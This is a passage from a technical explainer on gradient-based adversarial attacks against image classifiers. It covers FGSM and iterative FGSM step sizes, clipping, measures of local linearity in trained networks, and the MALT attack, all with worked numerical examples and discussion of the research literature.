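| 7 | (3.1, −1.2) | (1, −0.75) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| 8 | (3.65, −1.2) | (1, −1) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.2 |

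For two steps, the attack follows the same diagonal as FGSM. Then a passes 1/2.2, or about 0.45, and the gradient for b changes sign, so raising b now hurts the attacker instead of helping. FGSM does not account for this change, but the iterative attack starts lowering b at step 3.

From step 5 onwards, the gradient with respect to a is still positive, so each step moves a to 1.25 and the clipping returns it to 1. b keeps falling until it reaches −1. At (1, −1) both gradient entries point out of the box, so further steps change nothing. The loss there is 3.2, four times the loss FGSM reached. This is the highest loss in the box, because a loss that is linear in each input separately always has its maximum over a box at a corner, and the losses at the other three corners are 0.8, 1.2 and −5.2.

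Each of the first four predictions is off by 0.1375, which equals Kα²/2. The last four are exact because only b changes and the loss is linear in b. The error bound for the whole path is 8 × 0.1375 = 1.1, while the absolute errors add up to 0.55. The signed errors add up to zero because the two overestimates on the diagonal happen to cancel the two underestimates after the turn in this example.

The ascent condition holds at each of the first four steps. It is tightest at (0.5, 0.5), where ‖g‖₁ is 1 and alpha must stay below 2/4.4, or about 0.45. (This point also shows how cautious the condition is. A step of 0.5 from there goes to (1, 0) and more than doubles the loss.)

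With an alpha of 1, the same attack never improves on FGSM, however many steps it takes. The first step goes to (1, 1), as FGSM does. The gradient there is (−0.2, −1.2), so the next step goes back to (0, 0), where the gradient is (2, 1) again, and the attack keeps alternating between the two points. At (0, 0) the ascent condition allows any alpha below 1.36, so the step raises the loss. At (1, 1) the limit is only 0.64, and although the approximation predicts a gain of 1.4 for the step back, the loss falls by 0.8.

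Only changing the step can break this cycle, because both points are within the box and clipping leaves them where they are. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, observed cycles in attacks on real image classifiers. These cycles matter for choosing the step size.

### What the clipping contributes

Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024) prove in *Adversarial flows* that, in the max norm, a clipped sign step is still the best move available under the linear approximation. It is the best of all moves that change no input by more than alpha in this step and leave every input within epsilon of its original value.

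The inputs that satisfy both limits form a box, because the overlap of two boxes is a box. The argument behind FGSM therefore applies again, and the best value for each coordinate is the end of its permitted interval that matches the gradient's sign. Stepping by alpha and then clipping gives exactly that value.

This no longer works for a Euclidean ball, because the limits on different coordinates depend on one another. Moving a point to the nearest place in the ball therefore changes all its coordinates at once. Weigand and colleagues show in a drawing that the result can differ from the best point in the overlap.

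Because the clip treats each input separately, the other inputs can keep changing after one reaches its limit. In the example, if the attack stopped as soon as any input reached its limit, it would end at (1, 0) after four steps with a loss of 2. If it instead shrank the whole perturbation to fit the box, the fifth step would reach (1.25, −0.25) and then be scaled back to (1, −0.2), undoing part of the progress on b. After eight steps, b would be at −0.59 and the loss would be 2.71, compared with 3.2 for clipping.

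The version without an epsilon clip in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* would also end at (1, 0) after four steps of 0.25, because b increases for two steps and then decreases for two. It would take four more steps for b to reach −1.

Clipping can shorten a move but never lengthen it, so a clipped step still has an error of at most Kα²/2. It also reduces the predicted gain, because an input stuck at its limit contributes nothing. At (1, 0), for instance, ‖g‖₁ is 3.2, but only the 1.2 from b counts. Late in an attack, when many inputs have reached their limits, the ascent condition has to sum the gradient magnitudes of only the inputs that can still move. The largest step guaranteed to increase the loss may then be much smaller than the one computed from the full gradient.

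A very small alpha makes each linear prediction accurate, but each step then achieves very little. For a small ReLU network, *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) derives a bound on the gain of one clipped step that depends on both the loss and how far the perturbation moves after clipping.

### Accurate along the path, not across the ball

Small steps limit how long the attacker relies on each linear prediction, but they don't make the loss itself any more linear. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) use the linearity error, γ (gamma), to measure how far the loss is from linear. It is the largest gap anywhere in the epsilon ball between the true loss and the linear approximation made at the original input. In the example, γ is 2.2 whatever the value of alpha. The iterative attack reached (1, −1) through eight fairly accurate predictions, but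 the approximation made at the original input gives 2 − 1 = 1 there, while the true loss is 3.2.

Qin and colleagues use γ to bound how much any attack can raise the loss. A perturbation can change the loss by at most its predicted change plus γ, so the loss can rise by at most ε‖g‖₁ + γ, where g is the gradient at the original input. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, FGSM raises the loss by at least ε‖g‖₁ − γ, so it falls short of the best point in the ball by at most 2γ. In the example, it falls short by 2.4, and 2γ is 4.4. If a tester knew that γ was close to zero, one step would be enough to get close to the highest loss in the ball.

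The bound c · K · ε · α/2 limits how far the total gain along iterative FGSM's path can differ from the predicted total. It doesn't guarantee that the path leads to the best point, so the attack can end at a poor one even when the predictions are accurate.

Weigand and colleagues describe iterative FGSM as an explicit Euler method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically. The method computes a direction, follows it in a straight line for a short time, and then computes it again. FGSM is a single Euler step of length epsilon. They prove that as alpha shrinks and the total length of the steps stays fixed, the attack's path approaches a continuous curve that raises the loss as fast as possible, with a limit on how fast each input can change.

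In the two-input example, this curve runs up the diagonal to (0.45, 0.45), turns, meets the edge of the box at (1, −0.09) and follows the edge to (1, −1). The path with an alpha of 0.25 turns slightly late, at (0.5, 0.5), and reaches the edge at (1, 0).

The theorem assumes that the loss has a gradient that changes continuously and at a limited rate. It guarantees convergence only for some sequence of shrinking step sizes, not for every sequence, because the limiting curve may not be unique. When one gradient entry is zero, whether that input moves doesn't affect how fast the loss rises, so several curves are equally fast.

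### Ending at a lower maximum

The corner (−1, 1) in the example has a loss of only 1.2, but an attack that reaches it stays there because both entries of the gradient, (−0.2, 3.2), point out of the box. Starting from (−0.5, 0.5) with an alpha of 0.25, iterative FGSM reaches this corner in six steps, and the loss rises at every step, so nothing in the run looks wrong.

With very small steps, every start where b exceeds a by more than about 0.45 leads to this lower maximum. These starts cover about 30% of the square. An attack that starts from random points, as PGD does, would miss the true maximum about three times in ten with one start and about once in 400 with five. Making alpha smaller would not prevent these misses, because they are not caused by errors in the linear predictions.

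Qin and colleagues note that finding the highest loss in the ball is NP-hard for neural networks in general, but that gradient methods with several random restarts do well in practice. This agrees with the clustered maxima that Mądry and colleagues found, though the evidence comes from particular networks and doesn't guarantee the same result for others.

Proofs about gradient attacks also tend to guarantee only a local maximum of the loss. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) studies a two-layer network attacked within a small Euclidean ball, using gradient steps that don't take the sign. If the step size η is small enough, the attack very probably comes within a distance proportional to √η of some local maximum, in a number of steps at most proportional to 1/η². Halving that distance therefore requires a step size a quarter as large, which raises the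 bound on the number of steps sixteenfold. The result also requires a layer whose width is at least proportional to n²·⁵, where n is the number of input dimensions. For MNIST, n²·⁵ is about 17 million, so the theorem describes networks much wider than those people test.

### Steps that don't shrink near the top

Ordinary gradient ascent takes smaller steps as it approaches a smooth maximum, because each step is proportional to the gradient, which becomes small there. Taking the sign discards the gradient's magnitude, so a sign step is as long near the maximum as it is at the start.

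In the example with one input, the maximum of 6r − r² is at r = 3. Steps of 1 happen to land on it. Steps of 0.8 go to 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2, then keep alternating between 2.4 and 3.2. The loss at those two points is 8.64 and 8.96, close to the maximum of 9. The step that Balles and colleagues prefer, ‖g‖₁/K, would be 6/2 = 3 at the start and would reach the maximum in one step. They note that sign steps scaled this way converge with a constant multiplier, whereas plain sign steps of constant size don't.

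*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation* makes the same criticism of PGD, citing simple counterexamples in which sign methods fail to converge even on convex problems, where every local optimum is global. Failing to converge is a smaller problem for an attacker than for someone solving an equation, because one misclassified point anywhere along the path is enough, and the attack can check the label after each step. The attack can still fail if the step is so long that it keeps jumping over the misclassified points, as in the alternation between (0, 0) and (1, 1).

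### Networks with creases

The argument so far assumes that curvature is bounded, which strictly speaking isn't true for a ReLU network. The network's gradient jumps at the boundaries between its linear pieces, where the second derivative doesn't exist, so no finite K applies there. The convergence theorem of Weigand and colleagues doesn't cover such networks either. Qin and colleagues needed a smooth loss for their method, so they replaced the ReLU with softplus, log(1 + exp(z)), a smooth approximation of it.

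A weaker bound still holds when a step of size alpha crosses a crease. The jump in the gradient then adds an error of at most alpha times the sum of the absolute jumps in the gradient entries. This bound is proportional to alpha rather than its square, so halving the step halves the bound instead of quartering it. If the path crosses a fixed number of creases, the total error still goes to zero as alpha shrinks.

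Smaller steps do not reduce the total error when the path keeps crossing the same crease. Suppose the loss rises with a slope of 1 until r = 0.3 and then falls with a slope of 1. With an alpha of 0.25, the attack moves from 0 to 0.25 and then alternates between 0.5 and 0.25. The linear approximation predicts a gain of 0.25 for each step, but the loss falls by 0.15 on the way to 0.5 and rises by 0.15 on the way back, so the average error is 0.25 per step. Halving alpha halves the average error but doubles the number of crossings over the same distance, so the total error stays the same. On a smooth peak, the total would have halved. The attack still stays within alpha of the peak.

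A trained network has many creases, and the gradient jumps at most of them may be small. If so, the jumps together act like ordinary curvature over the length of a step, and the smooth bound describes the attack well enough even though its assumptions are false. The bound is no longer a good description if a few of the jumps are large. Which case applies depends on the weights of the particular network, so it can't be determined from the theory.

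## Measuring how linear a network is around an input

Researchers have used four main methods to measure how linear trained networks are near an input. They have searched the epsilon ball for the largest error of the linear approximation, compared gradient directions at two points, tracked how much the gradient changes along a line, and counted the linear pieces that a line crosses. Some concluded that networks are far from linear even close to an image, and others that they are almost linear. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the groups studied different networks and measured linearity along different directions from the input.

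### The largest error in the ball

The linearity error γ, which the previous section used to limit the gain of an attack, is

γ = max |L(x + r, y) − L(x, y) − g·r|

where g is the input gradient at x and r ranges over every perturbation in the epsilon ball. Nobody can check every point in the ball, so Qin and colleagues searched for the worst one with 50 steps of PGD, which raised this error instead of the loss. (The steps came from Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step length for each input value separately.) Each step needs a new gradient, so measuring γ takes about as much computation as a 50-step attack.

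The search may miss the worst point, so the value it returns is a lower bound on the true γ. A large value is therefore firm evidence that the loss is not linear, but a small value is weaker evidence that it is linear. This is because a gradient-based search is most likely to fail when the loss is uneven, which is what γ is meant to measure.

Qin and colleagues measured γ on CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of 8/255, using adversarially trained 28-layer networks. γ was around 10 for networks trained against attacks of one or two steps and around 0.1 for networks trained against four or more. An error of 10 is more than four times the loss of a model that assigns equal probability to all ten classes, so the linear approximation is useless over the ball. With an error of 0.1, the 2γ bound means that FGSM reaches a loss within 0.2 of the highest in the ball. A difference that small can still change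 the predicted label of an image close to a class boundary.

### Comparing gradients at two points

A cheaper test is to compute the gradient g′ at a second point in the ball and compare it with g. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, use the cosine of the angle between the two, which they call gradient alignment:

g·g′ / (‖g‖₂ ‖g′‖₂)

Here ‖g‖₂ is the Euclidean length of g. They draw the second point uniformly at random from the ball and average the cosine over many images. The average is 1 if the loss is linear in the ball and about 0 if gradients at nearby points are almost perpendicular. Each image needs only two gradients, so the test takes about a twenty-fifth as much computation as computing γ. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, still describes alignment as a measure of local linearity.

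A random point is an easy test of linearity, though, because it is typically only 0.58 times as far from the image as the FGSM corner in Euclidean distance, and it lies in a direction almost perpendicular to the gradient. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that among perturbations with the same max norm, the linear approximation is better for those with a smaller Euclidean length. Average alignment can therefore be high even if the gradient changes sharply between the image and the corner that FGSM picks.

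Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, followed a line from the image towards the edge of the ball. They cut it into 100 equal parts and computed the gradient at the end of each part. Their measure is the relative gradient change:

‖g′ − g‖₂ / ‖g‖₂

They computed it between the image and each point on the line, and between neighbouring points. In both cases, they divided it by the length of the gradient at the image. Each line requires computing 101 gradients.

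The relative gradient change is stricter than the cosine because it also measures changes in the gradient's length. If the gradient triples in length without changing direction, the cosine stays at 1 but the relative change is 2. A relative change c below 1 guarantees a cosine of at least √(1 − c²), so a change of 0.35 implies a cosine of at least about 0.94.

The relative change also limits the error in a step's predicted change. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) prove in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that, for a step along the gradient itself, without the sign, the actual change in the function differs from the predicted change by at most the predicted change times the largest relative gradient change within the step's length. If the relative change never exceeds 0.1, a step with a predicted gain of 2 gains between 1.8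 and 2.2. If it stays below 1, the function must move in the intended direction.

### Counting linear pieces

Sotoudeh and Thakur's ExactLine algorithm finds exactly where the linear pieces of a ReLU network begin and end along a line in input space. It works through the layers in order. Along the line, the input to each unit in the first layer changes at a constant rate, so one division gives the point where it passes zero and the unit switches on or off. These points divide the line into segments. On each segment, the inputs to the next layer also change at a constant rate, so the algorithm repeats the calculation there.

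A small example is a network with two units that scores loan applications. As the applicant's age goes from 20 to 30 and yearly income from $30,000 to $50,000, the input to one unit rises from −1 to 2 and the input to the other falls from 4 to −2. The first input crosses zero a third of the way along this line and the second crosses two thirds of the way along, so the line has three pieces, and the network is linear on each.

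In the worst case, the number of pieces grows like the number of units per layer raised to the number of layers. In practice, most units never switch along a given line, and Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the method took a few seconds on networks with over 60,000 units. Large ImageNet networks took more than an hour because of their max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small window. The method doesn't work on networks with smooth units or attention layers, such as most vision transformers, because these networks have no linear pieces to count.

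Counting the pieces also doesn't measure how much the gradient changes at each crease. On lines from an all-black image to a CIFAR-10 photograph, three networks had about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces on average. Sotoudeh and Thakur used the gradients along these lines to calculate how much each pixel contributed to the output. Excluding images that needed more than 1,000 gradients, between 92 and 223 evenly spaced ones were enough, on average, to get within 5% of the exact answer. The gradient must therefore have changed little at most creases, or the changes must have largely cancelled out.

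### The measures on two known losses

The differences between the first three measures are easier to see on two losses simple enough to work out by hand. One is the loss from the previous section, 2a + b − 2.2ab, whose gradient is (2, 1) at the starting point (0, 0), (1.45, 0.45) at (0.25, 0.25), and (−0.2, −1.2) at (1, 1). The other is the logistic regression example from the first section, in which an FGSM step of 0.1 takes the margin from 2 to −1.92.

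| Measure | 2a + b − 2.2ab, step of 1 | 2a + b − 2.2ab, step of 0.25 | Logistic regression, step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity error γ in a ball of that size | 2.2 | 0.14 | 1.46 |
| Relative gradient change | 1.39 | 0.35 | 6.3 |
| Cosine between the gradients | −0.59 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Does FGSM find the highest loss in that ball? | No | Yes | Yes |

Cutting the step to a quarter divides γ by 16 and the relative gradient change by 4, as the theory for smooth losses predicts.

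In logistic regression, the gradient of the loss becomes more than seven times as long over the step, because the loss is nearly flat where the model is confident and steep where it is wrong. Both γ and the relative gradient change are therefore large, even though FGSM finds the exact worst case. Both would be zero if we measured the model's score instead of its loss. The result can therefore depend heavily on whether a researcher measured the loss or the network's output.

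The cosine is the best guide in this table because, like FGSM, it does not depend on the gradient's length. But it does depend on which point the tester picks. For 2a + b − 2.2ab, the relative gradient change is 1.39 at all four corners of the box, while the cosine is 0.98, 0.74, 0.39 and −0.59. The cosine is lowest at the corner that FGSM moves to. Averaging over the corners gives 0.38, which hides how badly the approximation fails where the attack relies on it.

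The cosine can also overstate how linear the network is when a few input components have much larger gradients than the rest. If the gradient changes from (10, 1, 1) to (10, −1, −1), the cosine is 0.96, although two of the three signs that FGSM uses have flipped.

### Evidence that ordinary networks bend

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the linear explanation directly. They drew lines from MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images to versions that FGSM had perturbed enough to change the label, and counted the linear pieces on each line. They found many creases between the images and their adversarial versions, whereas a literal reading of the linear explanation requires both to lie on the same piece, with no creases between them.

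They then compared these lines with lines in random directions. For ordinarily trained networks on one of the two datasets, the median line towards an FGSM image crossed 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a random line. They take this as a sign that adversarial examples lie in unusually nonlinear directions, though the effect is modest and about a quarter of the lines had a ratio below 1. On the same dataset, the median ratio was 1.22 for networks trained with PGD and 0.98 for networks trained with DiffAI, which trains against provable bounds on the worst-case loss.

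A line can cross many linear pieces while the gradient barely changes overall, so they also measured the change in gradient. They compared the gradient on each piece with the gradient at the original image and averaged the differences along the line, giving longer pieces more weight. The mean over all images was above 250%. Two gradients of equal length can differ by at most 200%, which happens when they point in opposite directions, so for at least some images the gradient must also have become much longer.

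An increase in the gradient's length alone would not mislead FGSM, as the logistic regression example shows, where the change was 630%. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe the starting gradient as the one FGSM uses. If they mean the gradient of the loss, it is close to zero for any image the network classifies confidently, and a few such images could account for much of the average. A median or a cosine would have been easier to interpret. Still, a mean of 250% rules out a roughly constant gradient all the way to the FGSM image, and it is consistent with iterative attacks beating FGSM on ordinary networks.

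### Evidence that they stay straight up to the nearest error

An earlier test on larger networks gave more support to linearity. In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) studied three older ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG. They measured the correct class's score before the softmax, the final operation that turns scores into probabilities, because the softmax could distort a test of linearity.

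The first test was whether the networks were linear everywhere. If they were, a network's score for the perturbation alone, given to it as an image, would equal the change in score from adding the perturbation to the photograph. The two numbers were unrelated.

The local test used the smallest perturbation found that caused a misclassification. It measured how far the true scores between the original image and twice that perturbation deviated from a straight line joining the scores at those two points. The deviations were orders of magnitude smaller than the errors from assuming linearity everywhere.

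This is weaker support than it sounds, partly because assuming linearity everywhere is a poor alternative. The straight line also passes through the true score at both ends, while FGSM's linear approximation uses only the slope at the start. For a curve with constant curvature, the largest gap from a line through both ends is a quarter of the largest gap from the tangent at the start. For 6r − r² between 0 and 8, the gaps are 16 and 64.

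Luo and colleagues also found that the effect of a perturbation depends on where it falls. Keeping only the part on the object in the photograph reduced accuracy almost as much as the full perturbation did. When they kept only the part on the background, accuracy was about 40 points higher. They concluded that the networks are locally linear in regions that contain an object they recognise, and may not be elsewhere. They suggest this is because ReLU units respond linearly when active and not at all when off, and recognised objects activate more of them. As the perturbation grows, it switches more units off, and the score changes less than it would if the network were linear.

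*Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) adds up a similar error along the FGSM direction to compare adversarial training with defences that transform the image, such as JPEG compression.

### Why random networks are almost linear

Bubeck and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect near-linearity, and they present their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of the hypothesis of Goodfellow and colleagues. They study a network with one hidden layer of k units and random weights:

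f(x) = (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x)) / √k

Each weight vector w has random entries and a length of about 1, each a is +1 or −1 at random, and ψ is the activation function, such as ReLU. The sign of f(x) is the predicted class. The input x has Euclidean length √n, so its entries are typically about 1 in size.

When ψ is smooth, the random terms mostly cancel, which with high probability gives the network these properties:

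- The output f(x) is of order 1.
- The gradient of f also has a length of order 1.
- The curvature in any direction is at most of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

If the attacker moves the input a distance d, the gradient changes by at most about d/√n, which is small when d is much smaller than √n. A distance of order 1 is enough to change the predicted class, because the slope is about as large as the output. For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, √n is about 55, so one step of around 2% of the input's length flips the sign of the output.

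They describe the surroundings of an input at three scales. At the macroscopic scale, where distances are comparable to √n, the function may be very complicated. At the mesoscopic scale, where distances are much shorter than √n and the adversarial examples lie, it is essentially linear. ReLU networks also have a microscopic scale, with distances much shorter than 1, at which the gradient can jump when a unit switches. The proof handles these jumps by showing that only a few units can switch over such a short move.

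The theorem for smooth activation functions holds for any width that grows more slowly than exponentially with n. The ReLU theorem also requires a width of at least about n(log n)². *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* proves a similar result for a wider range of activation functions, with a step that becomes negligible compared to the input as n and the width grow. In experiments with one hidden layer, Bubeck and colleagues flipped the sign for all 10,000 samples once n and the width were above 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, but the sizes needed to reach 100% seemed to grow with depth.

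An FGSM step is not strictly mesoscopic, because its Euclidean length is ε√n, which stays a fixed fraction of √n however large n becomes. For a step of this length, the curvature bound allows a relative gradient change roughly proportional to ε. FGSM should therefore work well on a random network if ε is small compared to a typical input value, but high dimension alone doesn't guarantee it.

The more serious limitation is that attacks target trained networks, not ones with random weights. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured a gradient alignment of 0.85 in an untrained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and proved that it can't fall below 0.5 in a very wide untrained network with a single convolutional layer. After one-step adversarial training had gone wrong, the same ResNet-18 had an alignment of only 0.04, so training can evidently destroy the near-linearity that a network starts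 with.

Melamed and colleagues extend the argument to some trained networks. Suppose all the training inputs lie in a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than the input. Gradient descent only adds multiples of training inputs to each first-layer weight vector, so the part of the vector perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value. In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are black in every training image, so plain gradient descent never changes the weights attached to them. The network then stays almost linear in the perpendicular directions for the same reasons as a random network. Their proof covers networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function whose slope never gets close to zero. It assumes that only the first layer is trained, and it doesn't cover directions within the subspace.

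### Measurements on robust networks

Melamed and colleagues also measured the relative gradient change on two robustly trained networks from 2023, both taken from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. They used an epsilon of 4/255 for Swin-L, a large vision transformer for ImageNet, and 8/255 for a wide residual network for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes.

The gradient hardly changed along lines towards a random corner of the ball. Along the gradient direction, it also changed very little between neighbouring points, but these changes added up to a clearly larger total, which varied a lot between images. Melamed and colleagues suspect that much of this variation comes from images with no easily found adversarial example, because the outputs looked less linear on one such image.

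The total was nearly the same for both networks, although ImageNet inputs have almost 50 times as many dimensions. Melamed and colleagues take this as support for mesoscopic near-linearity, under which the change should shrink, or at least not grow, as the dimension rises. But two networks are weak evidence for a trend, especially since they differ in architecture and epsilon.

Their measurements also differ from an FGSM test in two ways. They used the gradient of the network's output, so the change in gradient length that affects the loss in logistic regression doesn't appear. They also scaled the raw gradient until its largest entry equalled epsilon, without taking the sign, which leaves most entries far below epsilon. If the gradient entries followed a bell curve, the line along the gradient would have only about a quarter of the Euclidean length of an FGSM step, whereas the random lines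 had the full length. The gradient direction therefore produced a larger change than the random directions over what was probably a much shorter distance. Nonlinearity along the FGSM direction could be even greater.

### Choosing targets by linear extrapolation

MALT, the attack in the same paper, depends on the outputs being nearly linear. Targeting every class of a 1,000-class model would take too much computation, so the attacker has to choose a few. Attackers usually choose the classes with the highest scores after the correct one. MALT instead estimates the distance to the boundary with each class by dividing the gap between the two scores by the Euclidean length of that gap's gradient. This treats both scores as if they changed at a constant rate.

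Suppose the correct class leads class A by 2 and class B by 3, and that the lead over A can shrink by 1 per unit of distance and the lead over B by 3. The boundary with A is 2 units away and the boundary with B is 1 unit away, so MALT attacks B first, although A has the higher score. This rule finds the nearest class exactly if the model is linear and the limit on the perturbation is Euclidean. Under the max norm, finding the nearest class would require dividing each lead by the sum of the absolute gradient entries instead, so MALT's choice is an approximation even for a linear model.

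MALT makes this estimate for the 100 classes with the highest scores and attacks the best nine with APGD. Melamed and colleagues compared it with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. On Swin-L, MALT reduced robust accuracy to 59.84% and AutoAttack to 59.90%, and MALT was about five times faster. It also succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did. Across the nine models they tested, MALT succeeded on one to three more images than AutoAttack out of 5,000 on ImageNet, and on zero to seven more out of 10,000 on CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-100, they ran MALT five times and kept the best result, which could explain differences of that size.

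MALT's speed is not evidence of linearity either. According to the MALT paper, AutoAttack needs up to 9,727 forward and backward passes per image and MALT needs 1,900, but more than half of AutoAttack's passes go to a component that uses no gradients. A more informative comparison, on Swin-L, used the same APGD attack and changed only the choice of targets. MALT's nine targets produced more successes than the nine highest-scoring classes, and the successes were more concentrated on its first choice. In some cases, the class that worked ranked only 18th or 52nd by score. A linear estimate made at the original image is therefore still useful at the edge of the ball, at least for ranking classes. But the ranking can stay accurate even when there is a lot of curvature, as long as the curvature affects the competing classes in similar ways.

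### Whether the results conflict

Robust training explains a good part of the difference. Using the same measure on ordinary and robust networks, Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer pieces in the robust ones for the same change in input. Qin and colleagues' values of γ fit this pattern, as they were about a hundred times smaller after training against stronger attacks. Melamed and colleagues tested only robust networks, which we should expect to be nearly linear, so their results don't contradict the 250% discrepancy and don't apply to undefended models.

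The result also depends on how far from the input linearity is measured. Luo and colleagues measured it only up to twice the size of the smallest perturbation that caused an error. For an undefended network, that distance can be very short. FGSM halved the accuracy of Inception v3 with a perturbation of just two grey levels. A network can be almost linear over two grey levels and strongly curved over eight or sixteen, which would explain why FGSM finds errors easily on ordinary networks but gains so little from a larger epsilon.

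The studies agree that networks are less linear in the directions an attacker uses than in random ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur found more creases towards the FGSM image than in random directions, at least in ordinary and PGD-trained networks. Melamed and colleagues found larger gradient changes along the gradient than towards random corners. Qin and colleagues also cite an earlier observation that the loss curves most along its gradient. Measurements in random directions therefore overstate how linear a network is for an attacker.

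The effect of network size is harder to judge. The ordinary networks that Sotoudeh and Thakur tested were fairly small, while the robust networks that Melamed and colleagues tested were large, so differences between their results could come from size, training, or both. Measuring the relative gradient change along the FGSM direction on a large network, with and without robust training, would settle this.

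### What remains of the linear explanation

At the epsilons that testers commonly use, many networks that had strong adversarial training are roughly linear over the whole epsilon ball, but ordinary networks are not. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear, since the more linear networks resist attacks better.

Defenders of the linear explanation can correctly reply that a function can be linear without being steep. By the bound in the previous section, the loss can rise by at most ε‖g‖₁ + γ, where the first term depends on the slope and the second on the curvature. If a network is robust and γ is small, the slope must be small too, because otherwise a single FGSM step would raise the loss a lot. Robust networks are then both more linear and less steep, and their small slope protects them. But defending the explanation this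 way means abandoning the original claim, because it attributes a network's errors to its steepness rather than its linearity.

An experiment in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference between steepness and linearity. Li and colleagues trained small MNIST networks with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, and attacked them with FGSM. They treated smaller weights as a way to make a network less linear. The networks' confidence on adversarial examples differed clearly with the penalty, but the accuracy curves kept crossing, so they could not conclude that linearity causes the loss of accuracy. Shrinking the weights of a linear model makes it less steep but leaves it exactly as linear. If all the weights and constants shrink by the same factor, only the model's confidence changes, not its predicted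 labels. The experiment therefore tested the size of the slopes, and its result has little bearing on whether linearity matters.

A narrower version of the linear explanation fits the evidence better. If a network's gradient is large relative to its output, and the network is nearly linear over a short distance, then a short step along the gradient will change the label. Bubeck and colleagues prove this for random networks, and Luo and colleagues' results suggest that something similar held for the ordinary ImageNet networks of 2015. Near-linearity explains why such a simple attack finds the errors, but not why the outputs of trained networks change so steeply in directions that people consider irrelevant. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier without adversarial examples shows that this steepness doesn't follow from linearity.

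### Measuring along the attack's own path

Iterative FGSM needs the network to be nearly linear only over each step. In the measurements on robust networks, the gradient hardly changed between neighbouring points on the line, which is encouraging, but those points were only a hundredth of the line apart. An attack with a step size of a quarter of epsilon moves 25 times that far in each step, and it moves along the sign of the gradient.

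A tester can measure linearity along the attack's own steps with almost no extra computation, because the attack already computes a new gradient before each step. The cosine between consecutive gradients shows how far the gradient's direction has turned. The tester can also compare the change in the loss with the predicted gain, which is the dot product of the gradient and the actual move after clipping. In the two-input example, either check would show right after the first step that a step size of 1 is too large.

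## Choosing the step size and the number of steps

Small steps keep each linear prediction accurate, but they limit how far the attack can move the input. N steps of size alpha can change each input value by at most N × alpha. If N × alpha is less than epsilon, an attack that starts from the original input cannot reach the edge of the epsilon ball, so it tests a smaller epsilon than the tester reports.

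If the step size times the number of steps is exactly ε, an input value that starts at the center of the ε-ball and takes even one step in the wrong direction can't reach the correct edge. Crossing the ball from one side to the other takes 2ε. An input value may have to move that far if a random start puts it on the wrong side, and nearly as far if its early gradients point the wrong way.

The two-input loss from earlier, 2a + b − 2.2ab with an epsilon of 1, shows the effect. Its highest value in the box is 3.2, at (1, −1).

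| Alpha | Steps | Reach | End point | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5ε | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 10 | ε | (1, 0) | 2.0 |
| 0.125 | 10 | 1.25ε | (1, −0.25) | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 2ε | (1, −1) | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2ε | (1, −1) | 3.2 |

On the way to the maximum, b rises to 0.5 and then falls to −1, so it travels a distance of 2. Four steps of 0.5 are enough to cover that distance. Ten steps of 0.1 cover only half of it, even though the error bound for a single step is 25 times smaller with the shorter step.

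### Rules in use

Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one grey level and set the number of steps, N, to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. That gives 5 steps for an ε of 4, 10 for 8 and 20 for 16. They chose the formula heuristically, to let the attack reach the edge of the ε-ball while keeping the computation manageable. If ε is a whole number of grey levels, steps of one grey level also keep every pixel at a whole-number value, so the tester can save the result as an ordinary image file without rounding the perturbation.

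However, a reach of 1.25ε leaves little room to change direction. With an epsilon of 8, a pixel that takes one step the wrong way can still get to the opposite edge, but a pixel that takes two ends up two levels short.

Torchattacks defaults to ten steps of 2/255, which gives a reasonable reach of 2.5ε at an epsilon of 8/255. However, the step size stays the same when the tester changes epsilon. On MNIST, with an epsilon of 0.3, the ten default steps move a pixel by at most 0.078, so a tester who changed only epsilon would report robustness at 0.3 after searching about a quarter of that distance.

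Setting α to a fixed fraction of ε avoids this mistake. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), which follows PGD runs step by step, uses ε/4 and describes this as consistent with common practice. Eight steps then give a reach of 2ε for any ε. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* compared step sizes from ε down to ε/75 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 150 steps per run and the best of ten random starts. Under the max norm, ε/10 did best on average, and 20 steps of that size give a reach of 2ε.

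Mądry and colleagues instead tied the step size to the number of steps, setting α = 2.5ε/N. For any N, the attack can then move a total of up to 2.5ε, which is enough to cross the ball and still move along its edge. With ten steps, α is ε/4, which matches the Torchattacks defaults at ε = 8/255.

The table compares the rules for three values of epsilon, in grey levels:

| Rule | Reach at ε = 4 | Reach at ε = 8 | Reach at ε = 16 |
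|---|---|---|---|
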